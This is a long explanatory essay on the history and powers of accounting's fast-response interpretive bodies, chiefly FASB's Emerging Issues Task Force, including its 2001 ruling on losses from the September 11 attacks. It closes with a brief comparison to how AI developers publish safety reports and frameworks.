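# Fast-response interpretive bodies in accounting, and whether AI safety reporting needs one

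## Why accounting standards take years and new transactions cannot wait

Accounting standards are the rules companies follow to measure and report to outsiders what they earn, own and owe. Writing a major standard can take a decade or more, but businesses keep inventing transactions that no rule foresaw. A company that signs a new kind of contract in March has to put some figure for it in its next accounts. Standard-setters have therefore added interpretive bodies, standing groups that can respond faster because they answer questions about existing standards without writing full ones. The United States has had the Emerging Issues Task Force (EITF) since 1984, and most other countries rely on the IFRS Interpretations Committee. A similar timing problem has appeared in artificial intelligence, where developers publish safety reports on models that they keep changing after release.

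### Who sets the rules and who relies on them

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, sets the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) that US companies follow. Under its *Rules of Procedure* (2011), FASB has seven full-time members who serve up to two five-year terms, and the trustees of its parent foundation restrict members' investments and ties to former employers. Its standards bind public companies because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US securities markets, has recognised them since 1973 and will not accept accounts that depart from them unless it has decided otherwise. The SEC also keeps the legal power to set accounting standards itself, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

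Most countries outside the United States use IFRS Accounting Standards, which are written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB has no single regulator backing it the way the SEC backs FASB. Each jurisdiction brings the standards into its own law or reporting rules, which is one reason the IASB has to leave a long gap between issuing a standard and the date it takes effect.

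Preparers are the companies that draw up accounts. Independent auditors check the accounts against the standards, and investors and lenders use the accounts to decide where to put their money. FASB puts the needs of investors and lenders first because most of them cannot demand information from a company directly and must rely on what it publishes for everyone.

### The steps of a full standard

A standard sets out when a company must record a class of transactions, at what amount, and what it must disclose about them. Both boards write standards through due process, which requires public meetings, a draft, a comment period and a vote before a rule takes effect. Brandon Browne, an accountant on secondment to FASB, described the American steps in the PwC podcast episode *Setting the standard* (2026). Someone outside the board, often a company or an audit firm, asks for a rule. FASB's staff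 research the question and bring it to the board, which decides by majority vote whether to add the project to its technical agenda. The board considers whether the problem is pervasive, whether the project has an identifiable scope and whether a solution looks feasible. Under the 2011 rules, the chair alone decided whether to add a project, after consulting the other members.

The board then deliberates in public and votes to publish an exposure draft, the full text of the proposed rule. Anyone may comment. For a comprehensive change to a major topic, FASB generally allows 60 days or longer, and the IASB normally allows at least 120 days. Staff summarise the letters, the board reconsiders the disputed points, and it may publish a second draft if the proposal has changed a great deal. FASB needs a simple majority to approve the final text, while the IASB needs nine votes out of fourteen when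 all its seats are filled, under the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026). The standard then takes effect after a delay that gives companies time to change their systems and contracts.

Both boards can shorten their comment periods, within limits. FASB may cut a comment period to less than 15 days in exceptional circumstances after consulting its foundation's trustees. The IASB can go below 30 days only if three quarters of its trustees agree, and it may never skip the comment period. Speed has not always been the goal. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973 - present)*, the foundation lowered FASB's voting requirement from five votes out of seven to four in 1977, raised it again in 1991 to try to slow down controversial standards, and returned to a simple majority in 2002.

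One reason to tolerate so much procedure is what happened when another body tried to do without it. In FASB's early years, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional association, let its own committees write rules for particular industries. According to *Some Reflections on Standards Setting*, a 1989 paper by J. T. Ball, then an assistant director of research at FASB, companies complained that the institute adopted these rules with very little consultation. When it began to publish drafts and, in some cases, hold hearings, they complained that it had become a second standard-setter competing with FASB. FASB eventually took over the industry rules and put them through its own due process, which took three years and produced fifteen standards. Ball thought that wide involvement slows the work and may sway the answers somewhat, but leads to a better considered rule.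 He was an insider with reason to think so, but the episode does suggest that companies will contest a rule made without a hearing, even when the people who wrote it know the industry well.

### Two standards, sixteen and twenty-six years

Revenue is usually the largest item in a company's accounts. It was also the largest category of restatements, or corrections to published accounts, when FASB proposed a project on the subject. FASB's *Proposal for a New Agenda Project* invited comments on the project's scope until 29 March 2002. IAS Plus' *IASB/FASB Joint Discussions* reported that both FASB and the IASB soon added revenue to their agendas and discussed how to run the work jointly. They issued a common standard on 28 May 2014, according to FASB's *Proposed Accounting Standards Update* (2015). FASB's chairman, Russell Golden, said in a statement in FM magazine's *FASB, IASB release historic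 revenue recognition standard* that US revenue rules had until then consisted of "numerous disparate, industry-specific pieces".

Companies could not apply the new standard at once. When it was released, US public companies were due to apply it to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2016 (Orenstein, 2014, *FASB, IASB Rev Up Transition Group as Rev Rec is Released*). Preparers raised concerns about implementation, and on 9 July 2015 FASB voted to delay the standard by a year (Journal of Accountancy, 2015, *FASB formally issues revenue recognition delay*). Public companies with calendar financial years therefore first used it in 2018, sixteen years after FASB had asked what it should cover. In September 2015, more than two years before those companies had to apply the standard, FASB was already proposing a set of narrow improvements, and it gave the public 47 days to comment.

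Insurance took longer. The IASB's predecessor took up the subject in 1997, according to The Actuary's *Back to the Beginning*, and the IASB added it to its own agenda in September 2001. In March 2004 the board issued a stopgap, IFRS 4, which let insurers keep a wide variety of existing national practices, as the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* explains. It restarted work on the full standard that September. IAS Plus' *Insurance contracts* lists the later milestones, which were a discussion paper in May 2007, exposure drafts in July 2010 and June 2013, and the final standard, IFRS 17, on 18 May 2017. The board first set 2021 as the effective date and later deferred it to 1 January 2023, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 17*. The full standard therefore took effect almost nineteen years after the board issued the stopgap.

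The three comment periods in the insurance project took up 447 days, or about fifteen months, of the nearly sixteen years between the IASB's agenda decision and the final text, so shorter ones would have made little difference. Research, deliberation and redrafting took up the rest. If the insurance project is at all typical, an interpretive body cannot save much time by shortening comment periods. To work faster, it has to choose questions whose answers are close to existing rules.

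### What happens while nobody has an answer

Suppose two airlines, Alder and Birch, each earn $50 million a year. An engine manufacturer pays each of them $30 million in cash for signing a ten-year maintenance contract. No accounting standard covers such a payment. Alder's accountants treat it as a reward for signing, which Alder has already done, so they record the whole $30 million as income at once. Birch's accountants treat it as a discount on ten years of maintenance and record $3 million a year. Each company can defend its treatment from general principles, and each auditor accepts it.

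Alder reports a profit of $80 million for the first year and $50 million for the second, while Birch reports $53 million for each. The two businesses are identical, and both report a total of $530 million over the ten years, but an investor who has only the accounts sees one airline earning about 50% more than its rival and then losing more than a third of its profit. Accountants call it "diversity in practice" when companies account for similar facts in materially different ways. A careful analyst could undo the difference if both airlines disclosed the payment and how they had treated it, but a new transaction has no disclosure rule of its own either. The next airline to sign such a contract can follow whichever precedent suits its managers.

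The example is invented, but a question in the same area, about payments that airlines receive from a vendor, came up in FASB's latest agenda consultation. Browne listed it among the topics on which the board had decided against a project. He said the board generally makes that decision because it does not think the issue is pervasive, thinks existing standards are sufficient, or sees no feasible solution. A question can therefore matter a good deal to one industry without the board taking it up as a project for a full standard.

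According to Ball, an investment banker told FASB's staff that many proposed transactions have a "shelf life" of about three months. The deals changed before the board could finish its due process. Ball added that FASB's members and staff were too far from daily practice to notice every new problem early, while partners at large audit firms saw the contracts as clients brought them in. Meanwhile, as much as a third of FASB's staff time was going into emerging issues and problems with applying existing standards.

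Early answers are also easier to accept. In Ball's experience the EITF was very good on emerging problems and "not so good on emerged problems", the old ones that had long gone unrecognised. In the airlines' case, this may be because both can adopt an answer with little trouble before either has published its accounts. Three years later, any answer means that one of them has published profits based on the wrong method. The standard-setter must then choose between having that company rework its past accounts, having it put the whole correction through a single year's profit, and letting old contracts continue under the old method. Ball thought there was no good way to move from old rules to new ones, and that boards settle for the least bad.

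### Where interpreting stops and amending begins

An interpretation explains how an existing standard applies to particular facts. The base standard is the full set of reporting requirements being interpreted, and an interpretation may not contradict it. Suppose a standard requires companies to spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. An interpretation could address whether a damaged satellite still has the useful life its owner first expected. Letting owners report satellites at market value instead would change the standard, even if the decision were presented as an interpretation.

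Under the *Due Process Handbook* for the IASB's standards, the IFRS Interpretations Committee first considers whether the existing principles and requirements give a company an adequate basis for working out the accounting. If they do, the committee publishes an agenda decision, which explains why no change to a standard is needed and usually how the standard applies. The IFRS Foundation says an agenda decision "cannot add or change requirements". If the existing text falls short, the committee may develop a formal Interpretation, but only if it can resolve the matter within the existing standards and the board's underlying concepts. The IASB must ratify the Interpretation, which then becomes part of the standards. The committee can also recommend that the IASB make a narrow amendment. It does not see itself as "an urgent issues group", and even an agenda decision is normally open for comment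 for 60 days.

FASB distinguishes interpretations from amendments differently. Since 2009, all its authoritative guidance has been in a single organised text, the Codification, which the board changes by issuing an Accounting Standards Update (ASU). When the EITF reaches a consensus and FASB approves it, the board writes the answer into the Codification through an ASU. An American interpretation is therefore an amendment in form, but it remains an interpretation in substance because the task force takes on narrow issues, which the SEC Historical Society describes as ones that accountants can analyse within existing GAAP.

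Neither distinction is sharp. The *Handbook* acknowledges that an agenda decision may give a company new insight into a standard's meaning, so that the company has to change its accounting although no requirement has changed. The company is entitled to "sufficient time" to do this. A finance director who has to rebuild a reporting system may see little difference between a new rule and a new understanding of an old one. The committee therefore cannot publish an agenda decision if four IASB members object. The *Handbook*'s guidance on packages of minor amendments gives a more practical test. If the board needs several meetings to reach a conclusion, the problem is probably too fundamental for the quick route.

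### Safety reports and safety frameworks

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. A safety report, often called a system card or model card, is a developer's published account of such a model's dangerous capabilities, the tests it ran to look for them, and the safeguards it put in place. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on these dangers: which ones it tests for, what results it treats as serious, and what it commits to do when a model produces them. The framework carries over from one model to the next, while a safety report describes a particular model as it was when tested. NTIA considered financial reporting an obvious reference point for checking developers' claims about their AI systems, and several organisations that commented on its inquiry wanted to borrow parts of the financial reporting system, such as a board to oversee auditors. An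 important difference is that a developer writes its own safety framework, whereas no company writes the accounting standards it reports under.

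## The Emerging Issues Task Force and its changing powers, 1984 to 2026

FASB created the EITF in response to a complaint from the trustees of its parent foundation. In 1982 the trustees reviewed the board's work and said it should provide more timely guidance, in a report that was largely about "standards overload", the grievance that companies already had too many rules. FASB's chairman, Donald Kirk, was livid and wanted to know whether the trustees meant more guidance, faster guidance or both. He could not get an answer, so he gave the problem to a committee of seven senior people from business, banking, law and accounting. Ball, by then retired from FASB, gave this account in the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with JT Ball* (2011).

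One difficulty the committee faced was that the people who knew about new transactions had nowhere to meet. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had a rule-writing body, but it could seat no more than five of the eight largest audit firms, then known as the Big Eight. A firm with a hard case would try to negotiate an accounting treatment with the SEC. According to Ball's 1989 paper, the committee found that FASB's guidance was already generally timely. It still recommended a standing group of auditors and company accountants who would notice new problems early and, if possible, agree on solutions. FASB took the advice, and the EITF first met in July 1984.

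### Members, votes and the SEC's seat

The first task force had 15 members. Eleven were senior technical partners of audit firms (the Big Eight and three smaller ones), and four came from associations of company executives and accountants. Investors had no seat, although FASB writes its standards mainly for them. FASB's director of research chaired the meetings, and the SEC's chief accountant and an observer from the accounting institute took part, but none of the three had a vote.

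Anyone could bring an issue by writing a paper on it, and anyone else could add a supplement. Before each meeting FASB's staff listed every answer they could think of and marked the ones they could not accept. The SEC's accountants did the same, and the two staffs discussed their views by telephone the day before. The meeting was public. When the chair thought the members were close to agreeing on an answer, he would state it and ask who objected. Ball said members could let an answer through if they could "live with it", even if they did not like it. If no more than two members objected, the task force had a consensus.

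Awkward questions could take three or four meetings. Ball recalled a presentation by Ford at a time when customers were leasing 85% of the company's Lincoln cars. Ford in effect had to sell each of those cars twice, first through the lease and again when the car came back, and existing rules left many questions about how to account for that.

Accounts of the voting rule conflict, probably because they describe different dates. Ball remembered that a consensus allowed at most two objections, while the SEC Historical Society's history of FASB gives a limit of three. *FASB Task Force Focuses on Attack Impact*, PLANSPONSOR's report on a September 2001 meeting, defined a consensus as agreement by at least 11 of 13 members, so the limit was still two then. In 2012 the limit was three. Since 2024 the task force has decided by simple majority, according to *FASB Selects 11 Professionals to Sit on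 Emerging Issues Task Force* (Bramwell, 2024).

| Date | Members | Members who had to accept an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| September 2001 | 13 | 11 | 85% |
| 2012 | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| 2024 | 11 | 6 | 55% |

The SEC's chief accountant could not vote but had more power than any voting member. He had the privilege of the floor, which let him speak on any issue, and according to Ball, his objection alone would block an answer. By 2012 the SEC could also advise the task force's agenda committee that it saw only one acceptable answer to a question, and it used task force meetings to announce its own positions. The SEC's *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003) set the expectation that SEC staff would refer questions to FASB or to bodies such as the EITF, and that FASB would answer in good time or promptly explain why it could not.

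### How a consensus took effect without a board vote

In its *Statement of the Financial Accounting Standards Board* (1985), FASB told Congress that its own standards had two kinds of backing besides the SEC's recognition. The accounting institute's ethics rules barred an auditor from stating that accounts followed GAAP if they departed materially from a FASB principle. State licensing boards could discipline an auditor who let such a departure pass, including by revoking the auditor's licence.

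GAAP then had four levels of authority. FASB's statements were at level A, and EITF consensuses were at level C, below the technical bulletins that FASB's staff wrote and above the staff's published questions and answers. Larry Smith, who became the task force's chairman in 2002, described this ranking in Bloomberg Tax's *Implementation Guidance* (2019).

In practice the low rank mattered little, because the largest audit firms and the SEC's chief accountant took part in the meetings. Suppose a listed retailer disliked a consensus reached in 1986 and wanted to account for its leases another way. It needed an audit firm to sign its accounts, and the technical heads of all the largest firms had just agreed to the consensus or at least declined to block it. It then had to file those accounts with the SEC, whose chief accountant could have stopped the consensus and had not. The retailer could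 still argue that its facts were different, but it would have had trouble finding an auditor willing to ignore the consensus. According to *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year to Leverage Emerging Issues Task* (Lugo, 2023), the task force's decisions in this period took effect right after its meetings.

At least two FASB members attended each meeting, and the staff reported back to the full board. The board could object to any consensus, but if it did nothing, the consensus stood. FASB seems to have been uneasy about the arrangement from the start. It was reluctant to let the task force issue pronouncements, so at first it only sold copies of the minutes and issue papers. It published the summaries in a loose-leaf service, *EITF Abstracts*, only after repeated requests.

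Ball had seen earlier how an interpretation could effectively amend a rule, when he wrote interpretations for FASB's predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board. That board had just issued a contentious rule on mergers, and problems appeared immediately. One member thought it was too soon to start amending the rule, so the board told Ball to deal with the problems by interpretation. As one result, a company that was 90% owned could count as "wholly-owned". "Well, that's obviously not so," Ball said in the interview. The board itself wanted to interpret the rule instead of amending it, so putting an interpretive body under a board's control does not by itself keep interpretations within the base standard.

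### Fewer issues, and larger ones

By September 1989 the task force had considered 200 issues, according to Ball's paper. It had reached a consensus on 131 and failed to agree on 25, and the other 44 had gone to FASB, the SEC or the accounting institute, or were still open. The volume containing the paper covers talks given from September 1988, but Ball remarked that the first American accounting bulletins had appeared exactly fifty years earlier, in September 1939, which dates his count to September 1989. The task force had therefore averaged about 39 issues a year, in line with the 30 to 40 that Lugo gives for the busiest years.

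The pace then fell. Fulcrum Inquiry (2003), a consultancy, put the total at 424 issues by August 2003. If the two counts used the same definition, the task force took up about 16 issues a year after 1989, less than half its early rate. Most of the slowdown came before the board began to vote on each consensus, so the later reforms cannot be its only cause.

Part of the explanation may be that individual issues had grown larger. Issue 00-23, on paying employees in stock, contained 71 questions and took two years and nine meetings, according to *EITF Finally Concludes Deliberations on Issue No. 00-23* (2002), by the consulting firm Frederic W. Cook & Co. The finished guidance was longer and more complex than the two documents it interpreted combined. The firm thought it had become harder than ever to be sure how to account for a pay plan.

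The number of issues kept falling after the reforms as well. The task force addressed 11 at its September 2002 meeting (IAS Plus, 2002) and discussed six in June 2013 (Mondaq, *EITF Update June 11 2013 Meeting Highlights*, 2013). In June and September 2023 it discussed one, the same question about convertible debt both times (IAS Plus, *EITF Snapshot*).

Mezias and Scarselletta (1994), in *Resolving Financial-Reporting Problems*, studied why the task force settled some problems and not others. They used the "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which problems, ready-made solutions and people drift in and out of meetings, and a decision depends partly on which of them happen to coincide. They modelled the task force as an "organized anarchy" of this kind, set within the established institutions of accounting. They then tested hypotheses about which features of the process bring order and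 which bring disorder against the task force's actual decisions. The results generally supported the model. Features associated with order made the task force more likely to resolve a problem, and features associated with disorder made it less likely. This is evidence that the way such a body organises its work affects whether it reaches an answer. The results don't show whether the answers were good, because agreeing on a bad answer would also count as resolving a problem.

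### From a veto to a vote, 2002 to 2009

The first big change was that a consensus took effect only if FASB voted for it. This most likely happened in 2002, though the date is a little uncertain. In September 2001, PLANSPONSOR reported that a consensus became part of GAAP as soon as the task force reached it, but a trade publication might have left out a formality. By April 2003, the board had to ratify a consensus before it took effect, according to IAS Plus (2003). Smith, writing for Bloomberg Tax, attributes the change to the board under Robert Herz, who was chairman by August 2002.

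Smith explained that many people already saw FASB as the only accounting standard-setter, while several other bodies were still writing rules. With the agreement of the SEC's staff, FASB asked the accounting institute to stop issuing authoritative guidance and brought the EITF under closer control. The timing also mattered. Enron, an energy trader whose accounts concealed much of its debt, had collapsed in late 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 to tighten financial reporting. The act required a recognised standard-setter to have procedures for dealing promptly with emerging issues "by majority vote of its members". Letting an answer take effect because no board member had objected did not fit that requirement well.

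The act also required that most of the standard-setter's trustees have no recent ties to audit firms. This requirement did not apply to the EITF, whose original membership would not have met it, since 11 of the 15 members were audit partners. By 2003 the EITF had about 13 members, including financial analysts and academics, according to the SEC's policy statement.

In July 2003 the SEC's staff recommended that FASB be the only organisation setting authoritative accounting guidance in the United States, and FASB agreed (IAS Plus, *FASB response on principles-based accounting*, 2004). According to the consultancy Fulcrum Inquiry, the SEC thought that standards built on broad principles would leave fewer loopholes and so less work for the EITF. Fulcrum warned that if the new standards did not have that effect, a restricted task force might be unable to supply guidance that companies still needed.

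Ratification took very little time. The task force reached a consensus on transfers of financial assets on 20 March 2003, and the board ratified it 13 days later, on 2 April.

Smith's account does not separate the two reforms, but Accounting Today's *In new due process policy, EITF issues proposal series* shows that the task force began seeking public comment on every draft in 2006. Until then it had sought comments only when an issue seemed controversial or significant enough. Russell Golden, then a senior adviser at FASB, said the task force's work affected companies, auditors, users and regulators, and it wanted to hear from them. The policy may have come out of FASB's 2005 review of the EITF, one of a series held every ten years, according to Compliance Week (2015).

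The first three drafts under the policy dealt with paid sabbaticals, convertible debt and taxes that companies collect from customers. Comments were due by 4 May, and the task force was to reconsider its answers in mid-June before sending them to the board. The longer procedure did not always produce uniform accounting. The answer on taxes, for example, let a company include them in revenue or leave them out, provided it disclosed its choice and any significant amounts it included. Golden said the task force had not thought it necessary to change current practice.

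In 2009 the Codification replaced the four levels of GAAP with one, so a consensus that the board approved now had the same rank as a major standard. That made a lighter procedure for the task force's answers harder to justify. Under FASB's 2011 rules, a majority of the board had to approve both the draft and the final text. By 2013, when Mondaq reported separate "consensuses-for-exposure" and final consensuses, the task force was also voting twice, so a narrow answer could need four votes.

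FASB also took over choosing the questions. By 2023, according to Lugo, the task force could work only on projects the board had put on its agenda. If every answer was going to amend the Codification, the board had an obvious reason to decide which questions to take up. But the task force members' main advantage had been seeing new transactions before FASB did, and they could no longer act on what they saw without asking the board first.

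### The 2024 reconstitution

Some respondents to FASB's 2021 agenda consultation, including companies, called for a stronger task force. Some of them wanted the EITF to be as nimble and authoritative as the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which chooses its own questions. Herz, who had by then left FASB, had already used a Compliance Week column to suggest improvements to the issues the task force addressed and to its voting (Herz, 2015).

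FASB granted about half of what the letters asked for. Its chairman, Richard Jones, announced in December 2023 that the EITF would control its own agenda again, but that its output would be "simply" a recommendation that the board add a project, with a proposed solution attached. Bramwell reported in April 2024, when FASB named the new members, that the task force could now take requests directly from outsiders. Five of the eleven members came from audit firms, three from companies, and three from firms that analyse accounts for investors or lenders.

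The move to a simple majority makes sense because the task force's recommendations bind nobody. When a consensus bound companies almost at once, near-unanimity was the main protection against a bad answer. A close vote on a recommendation does less harm, and the board can see how the members divided.

### Thirteen months for one kind of dividend

One of the first answers from the new process concerned preferred stock, whose owners rank ahead of ordinary shareholders for dividends and repayment. Some companies pay dividends on this stock "in kind", with more preferred shares instead of cash. GAAP had no rule for measuring such a dividend when the company classified the preferred stock as equity. The amount matters to ordinary shareholders because companies subtract preferred dividends when they calculate earnings per ordinary share.

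Deloitte's *FASB Issues Guidance on Measurement of Paid-in-Kind Dividends on Equity-Classified Preferred Stock* (2026) illustrates the rule. A company issues 1 million preferred shares, each with a liquidation preference of $10, the amount its holder must receive before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is wound up. The dividend is 1.5% a quarter, so the company owes 15,000 new shares. Some companies had been measuring such dividends at the fair value of the new shares, according to the AICPA's *ASU 2026-01* (2026). If the new shares were worth $12 each, that method would give $180,000. The new rule applies the stated dividend rate to the liquidation preference, which gives $150,000 whatever the shares are worth. The rule covers only how much to record, and existing guidance still determines when to record it.

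The task force voted on 25 March 2025 to recommend the project. The board added it to the agenda in April and published a draft in September. Bloomberg Government's *Preferred Stock Dividend Accounting Clarified by US Board* (2026) reports that the board voted in December to finalise it. FASB issued the final text, ASU 2026-01, on 23 April 2026, 13 months after the task force's vote. Companies with calendar financial years must apply it from January 2027, eight months later, but may adopt it early.

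Thirteen months is quick by the standards of the revenue and insurance projects, but much longer than the 13 days of 2003 or the three-month life of some of the deals that the EITF was meant to catch. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a gap in the rules for a familiar kind of share is not an emergency, and a single item is weak evidence about the process as a whole. Still, about twelve of the thirteen months came after the board had taken over the project. Control of its own agenda lets the task force raise a problem sooner, but does not reduce the time the board takes.

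Those who wanted a weaker task force had a good argument, because a small group, most of them auditors at first, was making rules that bound companies with no say in them. Each reform gave more of those companies a hearing or moved the decision to people accountable for it. The argument for a stronger task force is that a company closing its books this quarter cannot wait for the added process. It will settle the matter with its auditor and perhaps with the SEC, whose staff still resolve questions about individual companies' filings day by day under the 2003 policy. This is close to the private negotiation that took place before 1984, when other companies had no public meeting where they could hear the answer.

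## Losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001: an answer in 17 days

Most large US companies close their third-quarter books on 30 September, so in 2001 they had 19 days after the attacks on New York and Washington to work out how to report their losses. Many wanted to know whether they could show the losses as an "extraordinary item", a separate line near the bottom of the income statement (the statement of a company's revenue, costs and profit for a period). The EITF took up the question as Issue 01-10 and settled it on 28 September, 17 days after the attacks.

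A company first reported its profit from ordinary operations, then subtracted extraordinary losses, after tax, to reach its net income. According to Henry and Holtzman, two accounting professors at Seton Hall University, analysts generally ignored extraordinary items when they projected future profits, so classifying a loss as extraordinary could make a company look more profitable. On 18 September eight airlines asked FASB to let them classify a long list of costs as extraordinary, including severance pay and new security procedures.

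### The two-part test

The base standard was Opinion 30, which FASB's predecessor issued in 1973. A loss was extraordinary only if the event behind it was both unusual and infrequent. According to National Law Review, an unusual event had to be highly abnormal and at most incidentally related to the company's ordinary activities. An event was infrequent if nobody could reasonably expect it to happen again in the foreseeable future.

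Both parts of the test depended on the company's industry and location. *FASB rules on attacks* (Isidore, 2001) gave the example of an earthquake, which would fail the test in San Francisco and pass it in the Midwest. Opinion 30 also listed losses that did not count, such as those from a strike at a major supplier or from abandoning equipment.

The test therefore produced different results for different companies affected by the same attacks. A manufacturer whose office was destroyed had a strong case for extraordinary treatment, while an insurer had a weak one because paying for catastrophes is its business. MetLife accepted this and said it had always taken that view, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Life Insurers Say FASB Ruling On WTC Costs Will Have Little Impact* (2001).

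### A tentative yes and a unanimous no

At its regular meeting on 20 September, the task force tentatively agreed that many of the losses were extraordinary. Under the terms PLANSPONSOR reported, companies would put property damage and other write-downs resulting directly from the attacks in the extraordinary line, but insurers would not put policyholders' claims there. A company would generally not record a liability until it owed the money to somebody. A qualifying loss would count as extraordinary even if the company incurred it in a later period.

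The task force scheduled a draft for publication on FASB's website on 26 September and a final meeting for the 28th. Citigroup, which expected insurance claims and other expenses of up to $500 million, objected to the task force's different treatment of airlines and insurers. Geller (2001) reported for the Associated Press that Citigroup's chief financial officer, Todd Thomson, told FASB he failed to see what could be extraordinary if these claims were not.

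The task force's chairman, Timothy Lucas, expected the final meeting to confirm the draft, according to Heffes in *EITF's Reversal Recognizes Uncertainties*. Over four and a half hours, the members worked through examples of what would qualify and concluded that no version of the line would capture the effect of the attacks. All 12 voted to drop the draft (the thirteenth seat was vacant), and the task force ruled out extraordinary treatment for any loss from the attacks. Companies had to keep these losses in their ordinary results, but they could show unusual costs on a separate line there and explain them in the notes.

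### An airline's losses

Suppose an airline normally takes in $10 million a day and spends $9 million. The government grounds it on 11 and 12 September. The airline saves $3 million a day on fuel and landing fees, but still pays $6 million a day for staff and leased aircraft. Instead of earning $2 million over the two days, it loses $12 million, so the grounding leaves it $14 million worse off. When flights resume, it runs its full schedule, but frightened passengers stay at home and revenue falls to $7 million a day. That costs it another $54 million over the remaining 18 days of September, bringing the total loss to $68 million.

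The airline could have reported at most $12 million as an extraordinary item, the amount it spent on idle planes and staff. That was less than a fifth of the total, and the rest came from tickets it never sold. Lucas explained to Heffes that companies subtract extraordinary items at the bottom of the income statement, and that revenue they never received isn't on the statement at all. According to Investment Executive, FASB thought a line showing only a small part of the damage would hinder communication with investors.

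The US economy was also slowing before the attacks. The AICPA's *Audit Risk Alert* (2001) traced the slowdown mainly to a steep fall in business investment after the dot-com bubble burst. If the airline's revenue would have dropped to $9 million a day anyway, the attacks account for only $36 million of the $54 million, and the slowdown accounts for the other $18 million. Nobody can observe what passengers would have spent without the attacks, so two honest finance directors could easily choose different baselines.

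The choice would have affected how much the airline reported as extraordinary once it began to lay people off. If severance pay came to $30 million, a finance director who assumed that the slowdown caused a third of the fall in demand might classify $20 million of it as extraordinary. Another who assumed no slowdown would classify all of it as extraordinary.

American Airlines' *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report to the SEC, describes a real case of this kind. American cut its schedule by about 20% and eliminated about 18,000 jobs. It told investors that the weakening economy had been reducing demand for travel before the attacks. In Geller's report, Lucas also wondered whether layoffs announced a few months later would still count. Because the draft covered later periods, companies might have faced that question every quarter.

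The effects could be separated for some purposes. On 22 September President Bush signed a law that set aside $5 billion to compensate airlines for losses from the grounding, including lost revenue, and for further losses through December that resulted directly from the attacks. On 5 October Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated in *Financial Management* (2001) that the industry's losses would reach at least $5 billion. But it needed only a total for the industry, and it warned that individual airlines' losses would probably differ a good deal from their shares under the law's formula. Delta was unsure even how the government would calculate the compensation, so it recorded $634 million instead of its full share of about $654 million, according to *Note 2. September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attacks* in its 2001 accounts.

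In an aid programme, one department can apply the same method to every claim, but under the task force's draft each company would have made its own estimate. Many had a reason to attribute as much of their losses as possible to the attacks. FASB acknowledged that "reasonable people could come to very different answers".

### What the speed achieved

The task force reached its answer two days before the quarter ended, and FASB announced it on 1 October. Companies so had one treatment to follow before they published their third-quarter results, and none had to correct accounts already issued under the draft. The UK's equivalent, the Urgent Issues Task Force, took the same position on 18 October.

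Waiting eight days between the two meetings was worthwhile. The draft didn't work for airlines, the most obvious case, though it had sounded reasonable as a principle. If the task force had made its answer final on 20 September, companies would probably have applied it in very different ways. Publishing the draft also let a company that stood to lose from it object while the task force could still change its answer.

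The task force was fortunate that existing rules already let companies show unusual losses separately within their ordinary results, so companies still had a rule to follow when it abandoned the draft. Where no rule exists, as with the engine manufacturer's payments to Alder and Birch, abandoning a draft would leave companies still without one. Tentative answers can also keep circulating after they are withdrawn. In the November issue, Journal of Accountancy's *News Digest* (2001) still described the tentative positions and did not mention the reversal.

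A more serious problem is that the task force may no longer have been interpreting the base standard. Thomson Reuters' *Extraordinary Items Eliminated From U.S. GAAP* explains that Opinion 30 required a company to report an event separately if it met both parts of the test. FASB conceded that the attacks "were certainly extraordinary", and for many companies outside insurance they probably met both parts. The task force ruled out separate reporting because it would communicate the losses badly, which was not part of the test.

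In the task force's defence, the test was meant to decide whether an event qualified, and it offered little help in measuring the loss. Investors would have had little use for an amount that companies could not measure consistently. This is a good reason to change a rule, but the result looks more like an exception to Opinion 30 than an explanation of it.

### The critics and the chairman's reply

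Chuck Hill, director of research at First Call, a firm that tracked company earnings, told Isidore he was disappointed. In their earnings announcements, companies could still list whatever they attributed to the attacks. Hill thought an extraordinary category would have forced them to justify the indirect costs. Without one, he thought analysts would exclude the whole amount a company listed. "If I'm faced with all or none, I'm going to say all," he said. Analysts would know that the figure included some genuine costs but would have no good way to pick them out.

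Lucas replied that an extraordinary category would not have prevented these arguments. Lost revenue could never be included in it, so airlines would still have had to explain that loss separately. He was right about revenue, but he did not fully answer Hill's point about costs. Companies still had to decide which costs the attacks had caused, as Delta did when it attributed $1.1 billion of write-downs and other nonrecurring items to them in its 2001 accounts. The task force had kept such costs within ordinary results but had not given companies a common way to identify them.

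Much then depended on how candidly companies explained themselves. Lucas expected every company to make a good-faith effort. Steven Lilien, who chaired the accounting department at Baruch College, told Geller he had doubts. Many companies already promoted "pro forma" earnings, which show how they would have done under hypothetical circumstances, and they could now exclude the effects of the attacks too.

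### The end of extraordinary items

The 2001 answer covered only the attacks, but Henry and Holtzman concluded that in practice the task force had removed both terrorism and most natural disasters from the category of extraordinary items. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, FASB said that such disasters affect many businesses every year and so are not unusual and infrequent, according to Accounting Today's *FASB: Katrina not 'extraordinary'*. FASB applied the test more conventionally than the task force had in 2001. Even so, in the Los Angeles Times' *Accountants Say Katrina Is 'Ordinary'*, Daniel Noll, the accounting institute's director of accounting standards, said that accountants "on the same block" would disagree about the guidance.

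Companies could not report losses from the destruction of the World Trade Center as extraordinary, yet Henry and Holtzman found a company that had reported an extraordinary gain, from insurance money, after an accidental fire at its factory in Junction, Texas.

McCarthy, O'Reilly and Schneider (2018), in *Extraordinary Item Classification Eliminated from the Income Statement*, counted the US listed companies that reported extraordinary items each year. The number fell from 526 in 2001 to 317 in 2002, 43 in 2003 and zero by 2013. The main cause was a change to FASB's rules, not the task force's decision. Until 2002, FASB required companies to treat gains and losses from repaying debt early as extraordinary, whether or not they were unusual. Henry and Holtzman cite a survey of 600 companies in which 70 of the 78 extraordinary items reported in 2001 came from early repayment.

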